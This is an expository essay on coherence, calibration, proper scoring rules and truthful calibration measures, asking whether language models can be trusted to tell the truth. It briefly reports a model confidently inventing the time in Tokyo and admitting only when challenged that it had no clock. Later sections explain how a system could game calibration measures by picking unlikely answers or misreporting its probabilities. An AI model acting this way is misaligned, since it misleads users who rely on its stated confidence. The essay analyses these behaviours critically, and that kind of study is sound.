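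The isolation objection applies even to this modest claim. Coherence is a relation between beliefs, so a person could establish it without looking at the world. The world could also have been very different while the beliefs, and therefore their coherence, stayed the same. Coherence alone gives no reason to expect the beliefs to describe the world. A related objection is that for any coherent system of beliefs, there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. If coherence were enough to justify a system, it would justify whichever of the two a person happened to believe.

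Most influential coherence theorists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Laurence BonJour gave it to beliefs that arise spontaneously, such as the thought that it's raining when someone looks up. Paul Thagard's theory includes the rule that statements describing observations have some acceptability of their own. Under such a rule, the real records are more acceptable than the forged file on Stubbs because no one observed a hanging.

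This reply weakens coherentism, because coherence is no longer the only source of justification. Philosophers often classify the resulting theories as weak foundationalism, which holds that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some support but can't justify beliefs that have none.

Observations do not guarantee a true answer either. A language model's training text contains many observations, all of them second-hand. The old medical model's beliefs were consistent and included observations, but Marshall and Warren's findings came after its training. A model that can't take in new observations cannot correct such an error, even if it reviews its own answers indefinitely.

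### What agreement between witnesses is worth

In 1946, C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who tell the same story. Each witness may be unreliable, he argued, but if they haven't influenced one another, their agreement makes the story probable. A false witness could tell any of many stories, so two false witnesses are unlikely to choose the same one. Coherence here means that statements support one another, whereas in probability theory it means that a set of probabilities obeys the rules of probability.

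Lewis's idea can be written in a few lines. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. The witnesses are conditionally independent if

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).

In words, once someone knows whether A is true, hearing the first report tells them nothing more about what the second witness will report. Bayes's theorem then gives

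odds of A after both reports = odds before × P(E₁ | A)/P(E₁ | not-A) × P(E₂ | A)/P(E₂ | not-A).

Suppose A starts with a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each witness is three times as likely to report A if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A second raises the probability to 50% and a third to 75%, so the witnesses' agreement is valuable even though each witness is mediocre.

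The calculation depends on two conditions. One is that each witness's report is some evidence on its own. If a report is equally likely whether A is true or false, its ratio in the formula is 1, and any number of such reports leaves the probability at 10%. Michael Huemer and Erik Olsson proved this result, which supports Lewis against BonJour. BonJour had argued that agreement between independent witnesses could make a story credible even if no single report did. Huemer later rejected his own argument because he no longer thought the standard formula captured independence, but his alternative definition of independence has much less support.

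The other condition is that the reports are independent. If the second witness only repeats what the first one reported, the probability stays at 25%.

Repeated answers from one language model fail this condition. Suppose a researcher draws 50 answers to the ulcer question and all of them give stress as the cause. Conditional independence requires that, given the facts about ulcers, the first answer be no guide to the second. Although the software draws each answer separately, the first is evidence of what the model has learned, and so makes it more likely that the second will also give stress as the cause. The 50 answers are closer to one witness repeating a story 50 times than to 50 witnesses. They can still be informative, since a model's answers may vary more on questions it tends to get wrong, but researchers have to establish that by checking answers against the facts.

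Lewis's point about false stories is also weaker for language models. A popular misconception leads many models to the same wrong answer, and models from different companies can learn it from the same web pages. Agreement on a wrong answer is therefore more likely than it would be if errors were random.

Even when witnesses are independent and each report is some evidence for the claim, more coherence doesn't always mean a higher probability of truth. Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring the coherence of two claims, A and B, as P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)). When both witnesses report the same claim A, this equals 1/P(A), so their agreement counts as more coherent the less probable A was initially. In an invented example, each witness either knows whether A is true and reports it correctly, or guesses and reports A with a probability equal to A's initial probability. The table gives the probability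 of A after two such witnesses report it.

| Chance that each witness knows | A starts at 10% (coherence 10) | A starts at 50% (coherence 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 90% |
| 10% | 33% | 60% |

Of two pairs of witness reports, the more coherent pair is more likely to be true if the witnesses often know the answer, but less likely if they mostly guess.

A better measure of coherence would not remove this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson proved that a similar reversal is possible for every measure of coherence that depends only on the probabilities of the reported claims, unless the measure gives two agreeing witnesses the same score in all cases. He held the witnesses' reliability fixed in each comparison but let the claim's initial probability vary. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann held both fixed and compared two sets of three claims. One set was more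 likely to be true when the witnesses were less reliable, and the other when they were more reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability.

These theorems show that higher coherence does not always bring higher probability, but the two may still tend to go together. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, higher coherence usually came with higher probability on almost all the established measures of coherence. Incoherence is also often a good reason to reconsider. If a model gives one answer saying that an infection causes most ulcers and another denying it, a reader can tell that one of them is wrong without any medical evidence.

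### Truth as what stays the same

Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, argues that training a model to give high probability to its text is a poor guide to truth, because likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely things happen every day, as when someone wins a lottery, and a lie becomes probable if the training text repeats it often enough.

Before a lottery draw, a one-in-a-million probability for each ticket is correct, and a calibrated model would give it. The complaint is fair, however, when a model keeps giving the usual answer even after there is evidence of the unusual event, for example by naming a common illness when the test results point to a rare one.

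To show that likelihood isn't sufficient, Lopez-Paz imagines training text that endlessly repeats the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. A model trained on it would give "Berlin" a high probability, which would be correct by the standard of its training. A person would want to find the claim in many independent sources, including newspapers, encyclopedias, the radio, teachers and friends. If the largest source made the claim but all the others contradicted it, the person would dismiss it as an error or propaganda.

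He concludes that people should judge truth by invariance, meaning what stays the same when circumstances change. The idea comes from Nozick, who defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. In physics, for example, observers moving at different speeds measure different lengths for the same object. But they all get the same value for the space-time interval, which combines distance and time, so physicists have more reason to regard the interval as a feature of the world.

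Training can favour a relationship that doesn't hold in other environments, as in an example Lopez-Paz takes from earlier work with colleagues. A cause X₁ produces an outcome Y, and Y produces a symptom X₂. The amount of random variation in the cause and the outcome, e, differs between environments, while the symptom always has random variation of size 1. In an environment with e = 3, ordinary training would choose to predict Y as 0.1 × X₁ + 0.9 × X₂, because this rule has the lowest mean squared error, 0.9. Predicting from the cause alone, with Y = X₁, has an error of 9. But in a new environment with e = 0.1, the rule chosen in training has an error of 0.81, while the causal rule has an error of only 0.01.

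Invariant Risk Minimization, which Lopez-Paz and colleagues introduced in 2019, is meant to avoid this. It searches for a representation of the input for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the evidence that it outperformed ordinary training was limited. He blames the difficulty of the optimisation and the small amount of information in a simple label. If a classifier outputs "waterbird", nobody can tell whether it relied on the bird or the water behind it. A language model can write out its reasoning, which might reveal the shortcut if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

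This leads him to suggest a test that a language model could run while answering a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or circumstances could change the answer.
2. Have it answer the question from each of those perspectives.
3. Ask it what stays the same across the answers, and give only that as the reply.
4. If the answers have nothing in common, decline to answer.

For a set of symptoms, the model could answer from the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. The developer could also train the model on the shared answer. Unlike a majority vote among repeated answers, the procedure changes the context each time and keeps only what the answers share. If there are too many perspectives, though, what they share may be too vague to be useful. Lopez-Paz only sketches the procedure and reports no experiments with it.

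The old medical model would probably pass this test with its false answer. Asked to reply as a surgeon, a psychiatrist and a pharmacist, it would draw on the same pre-1980 books and give stress and acid as the cause each time. Lopez-Paz concedes that the contexts of a single model aren't independent sources, so they can reveal answers that depend on how a question is framed, but not errors shared across the training text. Finding those errors requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments. His conclusion matches the formal results about witnesses, whose agreement is much weaker evidence when they aren't independent.

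He also concedes that nobody can say in advance which transformations are admissible. In 1979 the stress theory was invariant across textbooks, newspapers and teachers, and a person who had checked all of them would have accepted it. It was not invariant under a change of treatment, because antibiotics can cure ulcers in patients whose lives remain stressful. But a researcher would have thought to try antibiotics only after suspecting an infection. Nozick accepts this circularity and describes science as a gradual process in which new facts suggest new transformations to test, and the tests uncover more facts. This fits how researchers came to reject the stress theory, but it doesn't give a developer a list of tests to run.

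The main counterargument Lopez-Paz considers is that a model trained on enough data would see every pattern in every environment, so developers wouldn't need a separate principle of invariance. He answers that the world keeps producing new environments. For the ulcer question, the kind of data mattered more than the amount, since another million pages of pre-1980 textbooks would only have made the model more confident.

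### Whether a model asserts anything

Some critics think it is a mistake to call a language model truthful. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) argues that current AI systems can neither lie nor make truthful claims, because they output exactly what their design and data determine. Lying requires knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. In his view, these systems can't even talk nonsense carelessly, since that would take a motive and some idea of the listener. He argues that people should instead hold the companies that deploy them to account, because those companies do have interests and knowledge.

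Rehak accepts, however, that the systems' statements can be false and often are, which is enough to judge their truthfulness in the sense of agreement with the facts. A thermometer that shows 40°C in a cold room is wrong, although it asserts nothing and has no motive. His argument is a stronger objection to calling a model honest, unless honesty means only that its statements match a stable pattern in its behaviour. The demand that companies be held responsible for false outputs is compatible with the standard in *Truthful AI*.

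Others argue that models do something like asserting, but without regard for truth. *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a 2024 paper by Hicks and colleagues, uses the term in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshit from lies. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies this idea to models trained on human ratings. He agrees with Rehak that these models have no beliefs or intentions, but thinks people can still assess their outputs as claims to knowledge because users treat them that way. He locates the indifference in the training reward, which favours answers that seem helpful, fluent and polite. In one of his examples, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47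 PM and admitted only when challenged that it had no access to a clock.

The example shows that a model stated something without evidence, but it doesn't show that the reward for pleasing raters caused this. DeVilling's claim that truth has no influence on the reward is also too strong. Raters can mark down mistakes they notice, and verifiable rewards don't depend on raters at all. The claim is most plausible where raters can't tell whether an answer is right and prefer the one that sounds better. How indifferent a model is to truth depends on how its developer trained it and on the subject of the question.

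DeVilling's more useful point is that a model's wording can hide its uncertainty even when its internal confidence is well calibrated. If a model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, it is perfectly calibrated on those questions. But if it words each reply as "The answer is X", users can't tell from the replies that 30% of the answers are wrong.

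## Mathematical results on calibration and coherence

Users can't tell which of a model's answers are wrong just from knowing that it is perfectly calibrated. Statisticians have worked out exactly what calibration doesn't measure, and how much accuracy a forecaster gains from coherence, which means obeying the rules of probability. Most of their examples are rain forecasts, because everyone learns the next day whether it rained.

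### Two calibrated rain forecasters

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days. Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben forecasts 90% on 30 days, 27 of which are wet, and about 4% on the other 70, 3 of which are wet. Both are calibrated, since rain falls as often as each of them predicts, but Ben's forecasts are more useful to anyone planning a picnic.

The Brier score reflects this. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, Ann's score is (30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²)/100, or 0.21, and Ben's is about 0.056.

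To see where the gap comes from, take all the days on which a forecaster gave the same probability f, and let o be the share of those days that were wet. The mean squared difference on those days is

o(1 − f)² + (1 − o)f² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o).

The term (f − o)² is zero when the forecast matches the frequency of rain. The term o(1 − o) is the variance of the weather within the group, which is zero if the days were all wet or all dry and highest if half were wet. Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the days, and let ō be the share of wet days overall. The average variance within groups equals the total variance, ō(1 − ō), minus the variance between groups, which is the average of (o − ō)². Therefore

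Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

or, with the usual names, reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is higher the better the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
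|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ben: 90% or 4% | 0 | 0.154 | 0.21 | 0.056 |
| Cara: 70% or 20% | 0.029 | 0.154 | 0.21 | 0.085 |

Cara sorts the days into the same two groups as Ben but gives them the wrong probabilities. She is miscalibrated but still much more accurate than Ann.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, divide forecasting into two tasks: sorting days into groups and assigning each group a probability. Calibration tests only the assigned probabilities, so it misses the expertise shown in the sorting. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone. However, the score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it compares forecasters fairly only on the same questions. On fair coin flips, for example, no forecaster can expect to score below 0.25.

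### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, define this property for a penalty s(1, x) that applies when an event happens and a penalty s(0, x) that applies when it doesn't, where x is the announced probability. A continuous scoring rule is proper if, for a forecaster who believes the probability is p, the expected penalty

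p · s(1, x) + (1 − p) · s(0, x)

is lowest at x = p and nowhere else. For the Brier score, the algebra is the same as before. The expected penalty is (x − p)² + p(1 − p), and only x = p removes the first term.

Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the probability she reports and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 60%, she expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.2425 for reporting 65%. If the penalty were the absolute difference, she would expect 0.48 for reporting 60%, 0.47 for reporting 65%, and 0.40, the lowest possible, for claiming certainty. The squared penalty is proper, meaning that an honest report minimizes the expected penalty. Log-loss, the penalty in next-token training, is also proper.

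Foster and Hart (2026) explain in *Proper Calibeating* that proper scoring rules also arise from ordinary decisions. Suppose the loss from carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of annoyance and the loss from getting wet without one is 4, so it's worth carrying an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Someone who follows Ann's forecasts carries an umbrella every day, for a total loss of 100. Someone who follows Ben's carries one on 30 days and gets wet on 3 others, for a total loss of 42. The loss from acting on a forecast is itself a scoring rule, and honest forecasts minimise its expected value.

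Calibration is useful here because, as Foster and Hart prove, the reliability term computed for a given decision equals the regret of a person who takes the forecasts at face value. Regret is the average amount she would have saved if she had known the true frequency of rain for each forecast she received. Ann's follower has no regret, because leaving the umbrella at home every day would have cost 120. She loses out only because she can't tell from Ann's forecasts which days are different.

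Ben's forecasts are at least as useful as Ann's for every decision, because he splits her single group into two. In other comparisons, the better forecaster can depend on what the user has to decide. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose ranking by the Brier score reverses under another proper scoring rule.

### What coherence guarantees

A forecaster who gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain is incoherent, because the two should add up to 1. Her squared errors for the two claims total 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to each claim has a total of 0.50 either way. The incoherent forecaster could therefore have known before seeing any weather that giving 0.5 to each claim would reduce her total by 0.02.

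Bruno de Finetti began the study of such cases with the squared-error rule. Predd and colleagues prove a general version for any finite list of claims, with any proper scoring rule added up over the list:

- If a set of probabilities is incoherent, some coherent set has a strictly lower total penalty however the facts turn out.
- If a set of probabilities is coherent, no different set does at least as well in every possible case.

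The rain example shows the proof geometrically. The two credences are a point on a square, the two possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both corners. Moving to that point reduces the penalty by 0.02 under either outcome, which is exactly the squared distance between the two forecasts. With more claims, the line becomes a region containing all mixtures of the possible outcomes. For other proper rules, a different measure of distance replaces squared distance, and the nearest coherent point still has the lower penalty whatever the outcome.

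An example from Predd and colleagues fits the ulcer debate if labels replace their abstract events. A model gives 0.95 to "a bacterium causes most ulcers" and only 0.55 to "an infection causes most ulcers". This is incoherent, because a bacterial cause would be an infection. The coherent pair 0.6 and 0.9 has a lower penalty in all three possible cases:

| What is true | Coherent pair (0.6, 0.9) | Incoherent pair (0.95, 0.55) |
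|---|---|---|
| A bacterium causes most ulcers | 0.17 | 0.205 |
| Another kind of infection does | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| No infection does | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The philosopher James Joyce used reasoning of this kind in 1998 to argue that rational degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. According to *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020), the argument for finite sets of claims is that a person with incoherent degrees of belief has a coherent alternative that is certain to be more accurate, whereas a person with coherent ones never does. This gives a reason to value consistency for the sake of accuracy.

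The theorem still allows a coherent forecaster to be less accurate than an incoherent one. Suppose a coherent forecaster gives 0.99 to no rain and 0.01 to rain, and it rains. Her total penalty is 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.96, almost the worst possible. The incoherent forecaster, who gives 0.6 to each, has a penalty of 0.52. In this example, becoming coherent lowers the incoherent forecaster's penalty by 0.02, while being right about the weather can lower a forecaster's penalty by nearly 2.

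Full accuracy requires coherence, since giving 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood obeys the rules of probability. But coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. The old medical model that gives 0.95 to stress and acid and 0.05 to an infection is coherent, so the theorem does not identify a better set of probabilities for it. With infection as the true cause, the model's penalty on the two claims is about 1.8.

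### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A coherent forecaster might hope that calibration will follow in time. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proves that she has no choice but to expect it. His forecaster is a Bayesian, someone who starts with probabilities for every possible history of the weather and updates them by the rules of probability as each day's weather comes in. The test works as follows:

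1. Each evening, the forecaster announces her probability of rain for the next day, given everything she has seen.
2. An examiner decides whether the next day will count in the test, using any rule that depends only on what is known that evening. The rule might pick all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days after a wet day.
3. The examiner compares the average forecast on the chosen days with the share of them that were wet.

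Dawid proved that the forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that the gap shrinks to zero if the test continues forever and includes infinitely many days. Given what she knows the evening before, she expects each day's error, the outcome minus the forecast, to be zero on average, so she expects the errors to cancel out in the long run.

The forecaster herself assigns the probability of 1, so the theorem describes her expectations and not the weather. In a comment printed with the article, Joseph Kadane imagined a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. That person is coherent and expects to be perfectly calibrated, but Kadane thought the forecasts would prove wrong before many days had passed.

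Coherence alone can't make the forecaster's expectation come true. Dawid notes that, under mild technical conditions, her forecasts will almost certainly become calibrated if some fixed random process produces the weather and her starting probabilities treat that process as a real possibility. Whether the true process is among those she considered depends on what the world is like.

The theorem troubled Dawid because it seemed to make learning from failure irrational. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's highest temperature, and the temperature exceeds it on 80% of days for years. Her own probabilities still give a 50% chance that tomorrow's temperature will exceed her median. If she adjusts her forecasts because of her poor record, she departs from the probabilities she started with, which is incoherent. Dawid thought she should adjust them anyway. He saw no such dilemma for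 a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users never considered it infallible and can modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with reality.

Kadane was less worried. No finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the infinitely long run, and no forecaster could state a probability for every future discovery and its effect on her forecasts. An ideal forecaster would already have decided how to respond to a poor record, but real forecasters only approximate this ideal, so they have good reason to revise their probabilities when their record is poor.

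Dawid had left open whether a coherent forecaster could correct herself so well that she would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that this is impossible. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), gives a simple version of the argument, in which an opponent called Nature sees each forecast and then makes it snow if and only if the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster is therefore badly wrong on the days with low forecasts, the days with high forecasts, or both.

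One reply is that real outcomes, such as the weather, aren't chosen to defeat the forecaster. Dawid pointed out that the sequences on which no computable forecasting method succeeds must be rare in one sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero. Belot answers that these sequences are typical in a topological sense, as are the sequences on which any given forecaster fails. Topologically typical doesn't mean likely, so Belot's result gives no reason to expect a real forecaster to fail. But it undercuts the idea that a forecaster's certainty of success is evidence of success, since the probability of zero comes from the forecasters whose reliability is in question.

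### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes. Nature can keep a forecaster who can't randomise from being calibrated, but a forecaster who randomises can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence of events. The usual assumption, according to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), is that Nature sees everything the forecaster does except the outcome of her random draw.

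Foster and Hart call some of the procedures that achieve this extremely simple. In one version, the forecaster uses only round figures such as 40% and 50%, and keeps a running total of errors for each. Suppose the days with a 40% forecast have had two more wet days than predicted, and the days with a 50% forecast two fewer. She flips a coin to decide between the two figures for tomorrow. If it rains, the error grows if she said 40% and shrinks if she said 50%. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. The weather can't depend on how the coin landed, so neither rain nor dry weather adds much to the errors on average.

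Rain can't be rarer than a 0% forecast predicts or more common than a 100% forecast predicts. So unless the record for some figure is already exact, there is always a pair of neighbouring figures where rain has been more common than the lower one predicts and rarer than the higher one predicts. Over many days, the average error shrinks to a remainder that depends on how far apart the figures are.

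A forecaster using this procedure needs no barometer or theory of the weather, so a good calibration record doesn't show that she understands the subject. But she does need to learn each day whether it rained, so her calibration still comes from the facts. A language model that never finds out which of its answers were right can't run the procedure, no matter how consistent it is.

An expert doesn't have to switch to this method, and throw away her knowledge, to become calibrated. Foster and Hart prove that an online procedure removes the calibration penalty from a forecaster's Brier score in the long run. The forecaster replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days when her original forecast was the same. If Cara's original forecast is 70%, and it rained on 90% of the earlier days when it was 70%, she announces 90%. The guarantee holds for any weather and any forecasts.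 Anyone with a record of outcomes can therefore repair miscalibration fairly easily, but no relabelling of Ann's forecasts could turn them into Ben's.

### Which days count, and for whom

Calibration also depends on how the examiner groups the questions. Suppose 30 of the 100 days come after a wet day, and 18 of those are wet. The other 70 come after a dry day, and 12 of those are wet. Ann's constant forecast of 30% is calibrated over the whole period, but it's 30 points too low after a wet day and about 13 points too high after a dry one.

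Dawid made the same point with a forecaster who treats each day as an independent draw with an unknown chance of rain. After r wet days out of n, she forecasts (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the overall frequency of rain approaches a fixed value, she will pass the ordinary calibration test even if her assumption of independence is false, but she would fail the test if it were restricted to days after rain.

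A language model's overall calibration can hide errors in the same way. A model might give 80% confidence to 100 answers about the heart and 100 about the stomach, and get 95 of the heart answers and 65 of the stomach answers right. The model is calibrated at 80% because 160 of the 200 answers are right, but a patient with an ulcer gets answers that are right only 65% of the time.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rules this out for a chosen collection of groups. In the notation for ordinary calibration, it requires that for every group S in the collection and every confidence level p,

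P(Y = 1 | c = p, the case belongs to S) = p,

up to a small permitted error. The groups can overlap, so a model might have to be calibrated for stomach questions, for questions from older patients, and for stomach questions from older patients.

The collection can't include every possible group. One possible group contains all the false claims and nothing else, and only a system that could already identify those claims could be calibrated on it. Dawid's test excludes such groups by requiring the examiner to choose the days before seeing the weather. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the collection to groups that a sufficiently simple computation can identify. Someone still has to choose the collection, and a model that is calibrated on every group in it can be miscalibrated on a group outside it.

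More demanding calibration tests are harder to pass without knowledge of what is being forecast. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) considered a much stricter test, in which forecasts must match frequencies on every set of days that a computable rule can pick out in advance. Any two sequences of forecasts that pass this test must agree in the long run. Dawid suggested treating the agreed values as objective probabilities, but they depend on the information the forecasts use. A forecaster who sees only past rainfall and one who also has a barometer could each pass the test for their own information and still give different probabilities of rain tomorrow.

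Calibration also depends on the unit being assessed. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, can attach confidence to each step or to the whole task. Suppose an agent gives 90% confidence to each of ten steps and is right about 90% of them. It completes all ten without a mistake only 35% of the time if its errors are independent, but 90% of the time if the steps in a task are always all right or all wrong. Its confidence in the steps is equally well calibrated in both cases. Lin and colleagues conclude that calibration on steps doesn't imply calibration on tasks. In real runs of up to 50 steps, they also found that pooling all the stages could hide overconfidence late in a task.

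### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

Recent papers examine whether a forecaster could improve her calibration score by reporting probabilities she doesn't believe. They call a calibration measure "truthful" if she gets the best expected score by reporting her actual probabilities. "Truthful" here describes her incentive, not whether her claims are true, so it is closer to honesty than to factual accuracy. Under such a measure, the old medical model would have no incentive to report anything other than its sincere 95% for the stress theory.

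Expected calibration error (ECE) isn't truthful, meaning that a forecaster can sometimes score better by not reporting the true chances. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which many events have slightly different true chances, all between one third and two thirds. If an honest forecaster reports each chance exactly, and the examiner groups only identical forecasts, every group contains one event. Its frequency is either 0 or 1, so the gap between forecast and frequency is always at least a third. For a forecaster who says 50% every time, the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. Wider groups reduce the advantage of the uninformative forecast but don't remove it.

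A forecaster who gets feedback can also improve her calibration score by misreporting later forecasts to offset bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced truthfulness as a requirement for calibration measures, using examples like this one. A forecaster knows that each of the next 100 days has a 50% chance of rain, that the 100 days after that will be dry, and that the last 100 will be wet. Suppose 56 of the first 100 days turn out wet. If she reports honestly throughout, her 50% forecasts are off by 6 percentage points. If she instead says 50% on 12 of the days she knows will be dry, her record at 50% becomes 56 wet days out of 112, and her ECE falls to zero. But her forecasts are worse, and her Brier score rises from 0.083 to 0.093.

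A forecaster can't improve her expected Brier score by misreporting her beliefs, because it is a proper scoring rule, but the score doesn't measure calibration alone. A perfectly calibrated forecaster of fair coin flips scores 0.25 however long she continues. Researchers want a measure that goes to zero for calibrated forecasters, stays above zero for miscalibrated ones, and is truthful, meaning that honest forecasts minimize the expected error. Haghtalab and colleagues came close by computing the error on a random subset of the days. The forecaster doesn't know which of her past errors will count, so she gains little by trying to cancel them. Under their measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest she could achieve.

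When the forecaster makes all her forecasts before seeing any outcomes, an exact solution exists. The measure that Hartline and colleagues propose works in three steps:

1. Pick a random boundary q between 0 and 1, and divide the forecasts into those below q and those at or above it.
2. In each of the two groups, add up the forecasts minus the outcomes, and square the total.
3. Add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of forecasts, and average the result over all values of q.

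The expected result is the squared error against the true probabilities, which is zero for honest forecasts, plus a term from chance variation in the outcomes, which is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The usual squared version of ECE also divides by the size of each group, so chance variation adds more to the error when there are more groups, and a forecaster can score better by putting every forecast in one group. The new measure removes that advantage. It still rewards expertise only slightly, because a forecaster like Ann is calibrated, so her error must also approach zero as the number of days grows.

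Applying this to language models requires another correction, because calibration tests often use only a model's confidence in the answer it chooses. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that a system can change which answer it chooses. Chance variation is greatest for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and almost disappears for one that is nearly certain to be wrong. A system can therefore sometimes lower its expected error by choosing an unlikely answer and reporting low confidence in it. Lu and colleagues add a small penalty for wrong answers, so that a system does best by choosing the most likely answer and reporting its true probability.

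They also compared the calibration of different versions of an image classifier, once using 5 groups and once using 2,000. Under the standard measure, the more accurate versions looked better calibrated with one number of groups and worse with the other. The ordering was much more stable under the truthful measures. The experiment used one classifier design on one set of images, so it's only modest evidence about language models.

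*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasters get daily feedback, any measure that reliably separates calibrated records from miscalibrated ones will sometimes reward dishonest forecasting, given enough days. Suppose each of the first ten days has a 50% chance of rain, and rain is certain on the next ten. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days will all be dry. An honest forecaster's record then looks badly miscalibrated, but she can make it look perfect by continuing to say 50% on the wet days. Because such opportunities are rare, the expected reward for dishonesty can be tiny, and the paper constructs measures for which it shrinks almost exponentially with the number of days.

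U-calibration scores forecasts by how much people facing different decisions could lose by relying on them. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that it can reward a forecaster for exaggerating her uncertainty, even when the true probabilities are changed slightly at random to rule out more contrived strategies. A developer who trained a model to minimise such a measure, or to minimise ECE, could end up teaching it to report probabilities that differ from its best estimates. A reward based on the Brier score would avoid this, provided that someone can label which answers are true.

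## Mathematical results on what training can guarantee

A base model learns to imitate its training text, but removing every false statement from that text may not make the model truthful. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model trained only on true statements will still hallucinate, meaning that it will present plausible falsehoods as fact, if it matches the text well and many facts appear in the text only once.

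### When every training document is true

Kalai and Vempala use the word "calibrated" in an unusual sense. Their model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often statements occur in text, not how often they are true. Let g(y) be the probability that the model produces the statement y, and let p(y) be the probability that the next document from the same source contains it. The model is calibrated if, for every level z that it uses,

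average of p(y) over all statements with g(y) = z is z.

This condition is a version of agreement with training text, and the old medical model could meet it by blaming stress for ulcers as often as the old authors did. It is weaker than an exact match, because a model that gives every possible statement the same probability also meets it, much as Ann was calibrated when she forecast 30% every day.

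Their main example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. No rule lets a reader work out such a fact from other facts. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a model made up whole sentences of this kind, most of them would be false. The argument runs as follows:

1. The training text leaves out some facts that its source could have reported. There is therefore some probability, the missing share, that the next document from the source reports a fact the model has never seen.
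2. Facts that appear exactly once give an estimate of the missing share. Take one document out of the collection at random. The chance that no other document contains its fact is the share of documents whose fact appears once, and a new document is in almost the same position as the one taken out. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.
3. A calibrated model gives unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as the source does.
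4. Almost all unseen statements are false, and the model can't tell which few are true. Nearly all the probability from step 3 therefore goes to falsehoods.

In its simplest form, the resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × F/H − 7/√n.

Here S is the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once, M is the model's miscalibration as just defined, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible false statements of the same kind, and n is the number of documents.

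Suppose a model learns from a million lunch reports, all of them true, and 40% of them contain a fact that no other report repeats. For every true report there are a million possible false ones, and the model's miscalibration is 0.02. The bound is 0.4 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.37, so at least 37% of the lunch reports the model generates will be false.

The bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than S. In the lunch example, it would produce a random unseen statement 40% of the time and a random training fact the rest of the time. It would be useless as a language model, but it shows that calibration doesn't require a higher rate of hallucination.

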